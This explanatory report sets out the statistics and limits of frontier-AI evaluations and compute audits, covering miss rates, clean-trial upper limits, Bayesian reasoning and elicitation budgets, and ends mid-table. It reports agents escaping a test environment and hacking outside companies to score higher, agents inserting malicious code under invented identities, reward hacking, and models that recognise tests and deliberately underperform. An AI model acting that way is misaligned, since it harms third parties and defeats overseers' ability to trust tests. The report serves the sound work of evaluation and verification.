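# How to State the Confidence and Limits of AI Evaluations and Compute Audits

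## What evaluations and compute audits are asked to detect

Saying "there was no violation" requires more evidence than saying "we found no violation". The weaker claim requires only a record of what the checker examined and how. For the stronger one, the checker also needs reason to believe that the check covered every place where a violation could have happened, and that it would very probably have detected one. For example, an inspector who visits four of a country's ten AI data centres (buildings that house thousands of AI chips) and sees nothing wrong can truthfully report that she found no violation. To conclude that there was none, she would also need evidence about the six centres she did not enter, and reason to believe that she would have recognised a violation in the four she did.

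AI developers, outside evaluators and governments make statements of both kinds about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. A compute audit checks how much AI computing power ("compute") an actor has, where it is, and what the actor used it for. A monitor is a person or automated system that reviews a running model's actions or reasoning and flags suspected violations, which are breaches of a stated rule. A check that finds no violations gives a clean result.

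This work is generally called verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also want warning signs that are early enough to reveal a breach before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable enough that a breach is very likely to be detected.

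A rule has to be specific before anyone can check it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the goals of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims". Such claims can leave out part of the goal. An auditor may establish that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or that the model scores below a set mark on a risk test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone must still show by separate analysis that the rule addresses the danger behind it. Even a well-founded finding of no violation therefore does not establish that there is no danger. Baker and colleagues also consider a party that refuses to cooperate, in which case the inspector may never see any underlying breach. An agreement could treat the refusal as a procedural violation, or presume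 that it indicates a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

### Forbidden capabilities, actions and uses of compute

Some rules forbid a model from having a capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Evaluators test for such capabilities. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the frontier-model evaluation organisation METR, developers' policies provide for evaluations that aim to elicit a model's full capabilities. The policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards are too weak for the risk. Evaluators typically run these tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

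An evaluator observes only the model's answers and actions on particular tasks, with particular tools, instructions and a particular budget. A success is direct evidence that the model has the ability. When the model fails, the evaluator can only infer that it lacks the ability, and the strength of that inference depends on how hard the evaluator tried to draw the ability out. An outsider cannot yet resolve this uncertainty by examining the model's inner workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges interpretability, the set of techniques for understanding those workings, inadequate for reliably verifying them to another party.

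Other rules forbid an action, though the ability behind it may be acceptable when used elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed a violation of this kind in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The score on such an evaluation measures capability and need not show any sign of a break-in. To detect one, someone has to examine what the agents did during the test.

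A monitor looks for forbidden actions in a record of commands, network traffic, messages and sometimes the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. The monitor infers whether an odd step was a real breach, and whether anything happened that the record does not cover. Evaluators can also look for forbidden actions before release by putting the model in staged situations. They observe its behaviour there and infer how it would behave in ordinary use.

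Even counting such violations can lead to dispute. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. How many of the 80 count as violations depends on the rule used to judge them.

Compute audits look for breaches of the remaining rules, which concern computing power. Wasil and colleagues consider two kinds of breach, training runs that an agreement does not authorise (for example, because they are too large or lack a licence) and unauthorised data centres. They describe ten detection methods. For six of these, the table separates what an auditor observes from what the auditor has to infer.

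| Method | What the auditor observes | What the auditor infers |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared imaging | Buildings, cooling units, heat | That the site is a data centre, and its rough size |
| Energy monitoring | Electricity that reaches a site | The number of operations the site performs |
| Customs data | Imports of chips and other components | That the imports exceed what declared sites need |
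| Data centre inspection | Chips and equipment on the site | What the chips did before the inspector came |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders report | That the report is true and complete |
| Chip-based reporting | Automatic notices of unauthorised use | That nobody has tampered with the chips |

The gap between the two columns varies. An inspector can count the chips in a hall with some confidence, but Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that detecting an unauthorised training run there would probably require chips that log their own activity. They also warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. The purpose of a computation is harder to establish than its size. An auditor could add tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors to existing hardware to measure energy use and patterns of communication between chips, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that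 such devices cannot show what the chips are computing.

### Training compute, FLOP and thresholds

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a large body of data. Each operation is a FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"), and the total number measures the size of the training run. A threshold is a total above which a rule applies. Wasil and colleagues cite an estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

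Suppose a rule requires developers to report any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible working rate for an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and cross the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An auditor has counted the chips and knows that the run lasted 21 days. At the assumed rate, the total is about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. If the working rate was 50% higher, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer should have reported the run. Because the number of chips and the length of the run are consistent with both totals, the auditor also has to find out the working rate or state the result as a range.

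Regulators are interested in compute mainly because it is easier to check than capability. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physical, so outsiders can detect and measure them and governments can restrict access to them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The supply is also concentrated, since TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A compute threshold can also apply during a training run, before there is a finished model to test.

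Compute, though, is an imperfect stand-in for capability. Better algorithms and data get more ability out of the same number of operations, so two models trained with equal compute can differ widely in what they can do. A developer can also make a model more able after the main training run by giving it tools, training it further on a narrow task, or allowing it more computing time for each question. An audit that confirms a total below 10²⁵ FLOP therefore supports a claim about the size of a run but only weakly supports a claim about what the model can do. Wasil and colleagues defend FLOP thresholds as relatively straightforward while granting that no single metric is perfect. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. He would block the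 training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety. He proposes no values for those thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. His approach targets the danger more directly, but it relies on evaluations, which have difficulty proving that an ability is absent.

### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, because computing power that its owner has reported to the auditor (declared compute) calls for different work from computing power the owner has not reported (undeclared compute). For declared compute, the auditor has to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. For example, the auditor might rerun a test on a declared model to confirm its score.

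To rule out undeclared uses, the checker has to account for all the work done in known data centres and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Even an officially listed data centre can contain undeclared compute if its operator reports only some of the work done there. A clean result from a country's declared sites supports a statement about the declared work at those sites, but a statement about the whole country also requires a search for what it did not report.

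Evaluations and compute audits both search only for things above a certain size. Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which spares smaller users the intrusion. A claim based on such a regime has the same limit, so "no undeclared training" would be too broad.

### Who makes the claims and who relies on them

Most of the claims are developers' claims about their own models and conduct. For example, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports Amodei's announcement on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. To confirm this claim about the use of computing power, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic's chips were doing in those weeks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that such self-reporting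 does not replace outside oversight.

Outside organisations carry out a growing share of evaluations. In November 2026 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its systems from inside. According to ITPro, Apollo Research is to judge whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether the company's safeguards would detect it. The answer to the second question strongly affects what anyone can infer when the safeguards detect nothing.

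Regulators and treaty bodies both rely on claims and make their own. A regulator reads a developer's report and may then tell the public that the developer complies. An international body that inspected data centres would report to its member states, though such bodies are still only a proposal for frontier AI. Under one scheme in the UN brief, a developer would notify its government before a large training run, and the cloud company renting out the chips would verify the notification before granting access.

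The people who rely on these claims, including legislators, company boards, the public, rival developers and rival states, often cannot repeat the check. Rivals have a particular stake because, as Baker and colleagues observe, a state that limits its own AI while others continue may put itself at a strategic disadvantage. A state that holds back because of a clean result may face that disadvantage if the result was wrong.

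### The calls for pacing in 2026

These questions became pressing in the summer of 2026. A week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, employees of the leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the frontier, which they said the world lacks. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that they were asking for a way to slow down if that ever became necessary. By September more than 1,300 people had signed, according to Fortune (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised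 actions by their models during cyber tests. That month the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The heads of the laboratories then took up the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His plan included verifiability, chiefly through outside evaluators with employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). CNA's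 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

Agreement among the companies does not make their commitments checkable. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, said independent auditing is a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until the companies settle their measures and publish them. She also asked for "scientifically valid" ways of testing models. Some of the newer proposals would be hard to check even with good tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that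 build their own successors. According to Diario TI, a developer would face an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before it could use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work. Neither a count of the developer's chips nor the model's test scores would reveal a breach. The checker would have to see what the developer's staff and systems used the model for during the wait, and tell safety work from the rest.

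## Miss rates and what a clean result shows

How much a clean result proves depends on the check's detection probability, which is the chance that it catches a violation if there is one. The miss rate is one minus the detection probability. The false alarm rate is the chance that the check raises an alarm when there is no violation.

An auditor can estimate all three by trying the check on cases where she knows the answer. Suppose she tries it on the records of 50 training runs that broke a reporting rule, and it flags 40. Then its detection probability is about 80% and its miss rate about 20%. If it also flags 5 of 100 honest records, its false alarm rate is about 5%. The detection probability and miss rate hold only for violations like the ones she tried. If all 50 runs used about 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site, she cannot assume 80% for a run a tenth as large or one spread over ten sites.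 A detection probability therefore means little without the kind and size of violation it applies to.

For an evaluation, the size of a violation is how often the model does the forbidden thing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that this rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the evaluator samples tasks, as well as on the model itself. Changing any of these procedures or choices can change the measured rate even if the model stays the same.

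### The upper limit from a run of clean trials

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials on a model that does the forbidden thing with probability p in each trial. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the evaluation's miss rate. If p is 1%, an evaluation with 20 trials has an 82% chance of missing the problem.

After n clean trials, the evaluator can ask which values of p would have made such a result unlikely. She sets the chance of a clean result at 5% and solves for p:

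(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model has no successes in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

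| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the rate | Violations in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 59 | just under 5% | about 50,000 |
| 299 | just under 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The upper limit is the highest rate that the clean trials fail to rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which examines when software agents may act without human approval, makes this point about a rule that requires ten clean approvals. The upper limit after ten is 26%, but someone who initially considered all failure rates equally likely would estimate the chance of a failure on the eleventh run at 1 in 12, or about 8%.

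The "95%" describes how often the method would give a correct limit over many evaluations. It is not the chance that this model's rate is below the limit. Calculating that would also require a judgement of how likely violations were beforehand. An evaluator who accepts lower confidence needs fewer trials. For example, *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify automated control policies, calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough to show that the rate is below 5% at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95%.

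### What the limit allows over a million uses

A developer may run a few hundred tests before release, and users then send the model millions of requests. After 299 clean trials, the evidence is still consistent with almost 10,000 violations in a million uses. An evaluator would need about 3 million clean trials to lower that upper limit to one expected violation per million uses. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one violation in the first million uses would be 63%. Keeping this chance below 5% would take about 58 million clean trials.

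The difference between a limit per action and a limit over many actions also matters at smaller scales. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* considers a failure rate limit of 0.5% per action. Over 1,000 unattended actions, a system at that limit would fail five times on average and have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to narrow the gap between testing and use at OpenAI. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed that model's last reply and had the new model write one instead. Before seeing how the released model behaved, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of its ChatGPT traffic. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 0.003% takes about 100,000 clean conversations. A behaviour just below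 this rate could still occur nearly 30 times in a million conversations.

For kinds of misbehaviour they already knew about, their predictions usually fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure used in training). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. More trials in the same simulation would not have corrected it, because the upper limit accounts only for random sampling error.

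Evaluators can also extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses each test query's probability of producing a bad response to forecast how risk grows with the number of queries. This avoids running billions of tests, but the forecast depends on future queries resembling past ones and on the rarest cases following the fitted curve.

### Ten affected runs in 122

When a check does find violations, the evaluator can give a range for the rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, described such a case in its August 2026 *Incident Report*. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to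 insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer refused the code.

Ten affected runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. The lower limit is the true rate at which ten or more affected runs would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true rate at which ten or fewer would.

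The pooled figure combines models with very different results. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine affected runs were of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
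| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 6.6% (one-sided) |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The five other models had clean results, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each. Nine clean runs of one model leave an upper limit of 28% on its true rate, which is higher than the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5. The data therefore cannot show that any of the five was safer than Mythos 5.

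These intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. Either problem can affect several runs. Counting the 19 actions as separate events would be even worse, since most came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

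AISI may also have missed some affected runs. It reviewed the records with automated scanning and expert analysis, but did not publish the probability that this review would detect an affected run. If the review caught 80% of them, the estimated total would be 12 or 13, compared with the ten it found. AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

### Testing the claim that a capability is absent

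In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided hypothesis test to decide whether a capability is absent. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀ and assumes that the model's true success rate is at least that high. She then runs n trials and counts k successes. If a model at the threshold would produce k or fewer successes at most 5% of the time, she rejects this assumption and concludes that the rate is below p₀. With a threshold of 1%, she needs 299 trials if none succeeds, 473 if one does and 628 if two do.

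A strict test can also fail a safe model. If a model's true rate is 0.1%, it has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 trials, and a single success would prevent the evaluator from certifying it. If she plans 628 trials and allows two successes, the chance of certifying the same model, called the power of the test, rises from 74% to 97%.

The paper's sequential version lets the evaluator stop early. After each trial, she divides the probability of the results so far at the threshold rate by their probability at a lower, acceptable rate. She stops when this ratio is high or low enough. With a threshold of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.1%, each clean trial lowers the ratio by about 0.9%, and each success multiplies it by ten. If both kinds of error are limited to 5%, she can stop after 326 clean trials in a row, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% would need roughly 400 trials on average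 instead of 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report needing up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance. If she uses the ordinary formula but stops whenever the results look good, she will certify too many unsafe models. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule for failures that nobody has seen yet. The rule continually updates an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a new failure. With high probability, this limit stays at or above the true chance throughout testing, so testing can stop once the limit is low enough. The guarantee applies to inputs drawn independently from one unchanging distribution.

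Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model on at least one of them. If a model sits exactly at the threshold for 20 capabilities, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. This allows each test a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%, so a 1% threshold requires 597 clean trials per capability, about twice as many as at 5%. They also give the Simes correction, which ranks the results by strength and applies a less strict standard to the weaker ones.

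They then applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, because the evaluators had run too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied.

Kaur's results for eight published sets of test prompts are similar but more mixed. A model that produced harmful output in 0.1% of trials would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313. At a rate of 1%, seven of the eight sets are large enough to keep the miss rate below 5%. A clean result can therefore be good evidence against common misbehaviour but almost no evidence against rare misbehaviour. Kaur assumed the 0.1% and 1% rates and did not measure them on the models.

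### How late a test may detect a new danger

Developers keep making models more capable, so regulators also need to know how long after a model crosses a danger threshold their tests are likely to detect it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a theoretical model of this delay. They place all dangers on one scale, from mild to severe, and give the tests at each level a sensitivity. The evaluator's estimate is the most severe level that any test detects. If the true level is y, the threshold is y* and the sensitivity is a constant k between them, the chance of missing the crossing is:

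exp(−k × (y − y*))

When the sensitivity varies, its integral from y* to y replaces k × (y − y*). The miss rate is therefore highest just after the AI system crosses the threshold and falls as the system moves further past it.

In the illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the danger rises by one unit per time step. A sensitivity of 0.5 reproduces the weaker set of tests, which has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. When these tests detect the crossing, they are 1.5 steps late on average. Tests four times as sensitive detect it half a step late.

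The delay depends heavily on tests for levels beyond the threshold. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, the weaker set misses the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region, even the better set has a more than 80% chance of missing it. Bova and colleagues argue that competition between developers could cause such a gap by drawing money and time away from tests for the next level of danger.

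The numbers are illustrative, and the paper acknowledges that real sensitivities are hard to infer from published evaluations. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that dangers arrive in order of severity. It is useful because it shows that a long run of clean results can continue well past the threshold if the tests were weak at the levels that mattered.

In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated how budget cuts affect an evaluator's ability to detect when a model can do tasks that take a person roughly two weeks. He assumed that the length of task models can complete doubles about every seven months, and that an evaluator short of money drops the hardest and most expensive tasks. When the evaluator used a weighted average of success rates, budget cuts delayed detection and sometimes prevented it. When the evaluator fitted a curve of success against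 task length, the delays disappeared, because easier tasks also helped to locate the curve. However, Bova generated the simulated results from a curve of the same shape, which favours curve fitting. The method could miss a real model whose abilities jumped at the hardest tasks.

### The chance of a violation after a clean result

A board or regulator usually wants to know how likely it is that the developer broke the rule, given that the check found nothing. The miss rate alone cannot answer this, because the answer also depends on how likely a violation was before the check. Call this earlier probability the prior, q. With detection probability d and false alarm rate f, Bayes' rule gives:

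P(violation after a clean result) = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

If 100 of 1,000 developers have broken a rule, the prior probability of a violation is 10%. A check that detects 80% of violators misses 20 of them. With a 5% false alarm rate, it also gives clean results to 855 of the 900 compliant developers. Violators therefore receive 20 of the 875 clean results, so the chance of a violation after a clean result is about 2.3%. If the check detects only half of violators at the same false alarm rate, it misses 50, and that chance is about 5.5%.

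| Prior chance of a violation | After a clean result, 50% detection | After a clean result, 80% detection | After a clean result, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 34.5% | 17.4% | 5.0% |

The prior can matter more than the quality of the check. A regulator who trusts a developer and a rival who suspects it may accept the same 80% detection probability. After a clean result, the regulator, with a prior of 1%, would put the probability of a violation at 0.2%, while the rival, with a prior of 50%, would put it at 17.4%. Publishing the detection probability and the false alarm rate lets each reader apply their own prior.

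False alarms also affect how much a clean result shows. Kaur compares red-teaming campaigns in which experts adapt their attacks as they go. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the rate for acceptable models is 85% instead, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a later failure reassuring.

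To estimate the detection probability, Kaur recommends testing the procedure on a positive control, a reference model that the evaluator knows has the dangerous capability. The estimate is the share of attempts in which the procedure elicits the capability from this model. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the resulting rate.

An automated judge that scores the trials can also miss successes. Suppose the judge recognises only 80% of successes and the evaluator sees 299 clean scores. The 1% limit then applies only to successes the judge would recognise, so the limit on all successes is about 1.25%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled sample and builds them into the test. With few human labels, the test is harder to pass.

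### Combining checks

A regulator can lower the miss rate by using several checks. If three checks each catch 60% of violations and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a violation is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they catch 93.6%. If all three miss the same violations, together they still catch only 60%.

Suppose the prior probability of a violation is 10%, and each check has a 40% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Three clean results from independent checks lower the probability of a violation to 0.8%. If the checks always agree, three clean results lower it only to 4.5%, the same as one. But independent checks also raise more false alarms, so if an alarm from any of the three triggers an investigation, about 14% of compliant developers will be investigated, compared with 5% when the checks always agree.

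Most real combinations lie between these extremes. Suppose one violation in five is concealed in a way that defeats every check, and each check independently catches 75% of the rest. Each check then catches 60% of all violations, three together catch about 79%, and adding more checks could never raise the total above 80%. To find out whether checks tend to miss the same violations, an auditor would have to try them all on the same known violations and count how often they miss together, because their separate detection probabilities don't show how much their misses overlap.

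Checks tend to fail together when they rely on the same evidence. For example, an automated monitor and a human reviewer who read the same incomplete log will both miss whatever it omits. Kaur makes a similar argument about a model that recognises a test and adopts one strategy throughout it. All the results then depend on that one choice, which limits how much they can reveal in total, however many tests the evaluator runs.

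### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The zero-success limit rests on the assumptions that the trials are independent, that they represent the situations the claim covers, and that nobody is adapting to the check. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI.

Trials are not independent when evaluators write many versions of the same prompt, since a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 clean trials then carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation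 directly. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using more varied tasks. They should count an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts.

Some reports do not give enough information to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can therefore calculate an interval for prompts, 0.33% to 3.09%, but not for responses, which are what users receive.

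Representative tasks are harder to obtain. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Without evidence linking the test tasks to real ones, a clean result places no limit on the failure rate in use, because every failure could occur in situations the evaluator never tried. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family. Someone must still define the family, and users may give the system tasks outside it.

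The conditions of a trial can differ from those of use even when the task is the same. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* acknowledges that its clean approvals measure failures while a human is reviewing the agent, but the operator needs the failure rate after the human stops reviewing it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives limits on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task, warns that its certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, including that results carry over from the test to the real setting.

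The calculation is least reliable when a model or developer is trying to hide a violation, because the formula assumes that each clean trial had a separate chance of catching it. A model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms removes that chance from every trial, and a developer can do the same to a compute audit by choosing which records the auditor sees. If 10% of violators can do this reliably, the miss rate for all violators cannot fall below 10%, however many trials the evaluator runs. An auditor can keep the developer from showing her only harmless records by picking them at random, but she can only pick from records that exist.

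## Why failing a test does not prove inability

The zero-success limit, such as 1% after 299 clean trials, holds only for the tasks, tools and budget that the evaluator used. A developer who says that the model cannot do something dangerous is making a broader claim, which depends on four premises:

1. The tasks represent the danger, so a model that could do the dangerous thing would have passed.
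2. The evaluator worked at least as hard as a real user would to get a success.
3. The evaluator scored the results correctly.
4. Tools and techniques that appear after the test will not add much to what the model can do.

Repeating a test does not show that a model is unable to do a task if every run stops too early for the model to finish. For example, AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to attack. One range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes). An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens could therefore have recorded 299 failures by a model that was able to finish with a larger budget.

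### Tasks that stand in for the danger

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer and usually smaller. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify* that failing a proxy supports a claim of inability only if a model must be able to do the proxy to do the dangerous task. If the model could cause the same harm another way, it could fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

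When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model failed a range called Cooling Tower. The range focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, but the model got stuck in sections that involved ordinary IT. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

A proxy can also be too hard to be informative. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half the participants had AI tools, and the differences between the two groups in how many completed a whole attack were mostly not statistically significant. But nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. This is some evidence that the tools were not enough for those participants to complete the harder attacks, but completion rates cannot show whether the tools helped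 them get further.

When the concern is misuse by people, evaluators can answer the objection by working with experts who know the routes attackers would try. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might be enough, though it becomes difficult when the attacker is a state. They see no comparable answer for a model acting on its own, because it might find routes that no human has considered.

Another reply is that tests are often easier than real work, so failing one is stronger evidence of inability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained, with clear success criteria, and acknowledges that AI agents do worse on messier work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on such tests greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. This reply is strongest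 for dangers that require judgement and weaker for hacking, where an attacker can usually check whether an exploit worked.

### Elicitation, harness and token budget

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability. They can improve the prompts, train the model further on the task, or give it a better harness. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, records what it has done, and runs the loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. Evaluators also set the token budget, the number of tokens the model may use before the run stops.

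A harness can determine whether a model finishes a long task. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task can exceed that limit. Some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier steps with a summary so that the model can continue. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 performs better on OpenAI's cyber ranges with compaction. An evaluator who tested the model without compaction might mistake a loss of context for a lack of hacking skill.

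The playbook also cites a cyber-range evaluation in which AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, so even the score at 100 million tokens is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. Across cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that when a task takes a skilled person twice as long, a model needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also estimated the length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, this length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

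The effect varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) with much larger budgets than usual, compaction, and repeated chances to submit an answer.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
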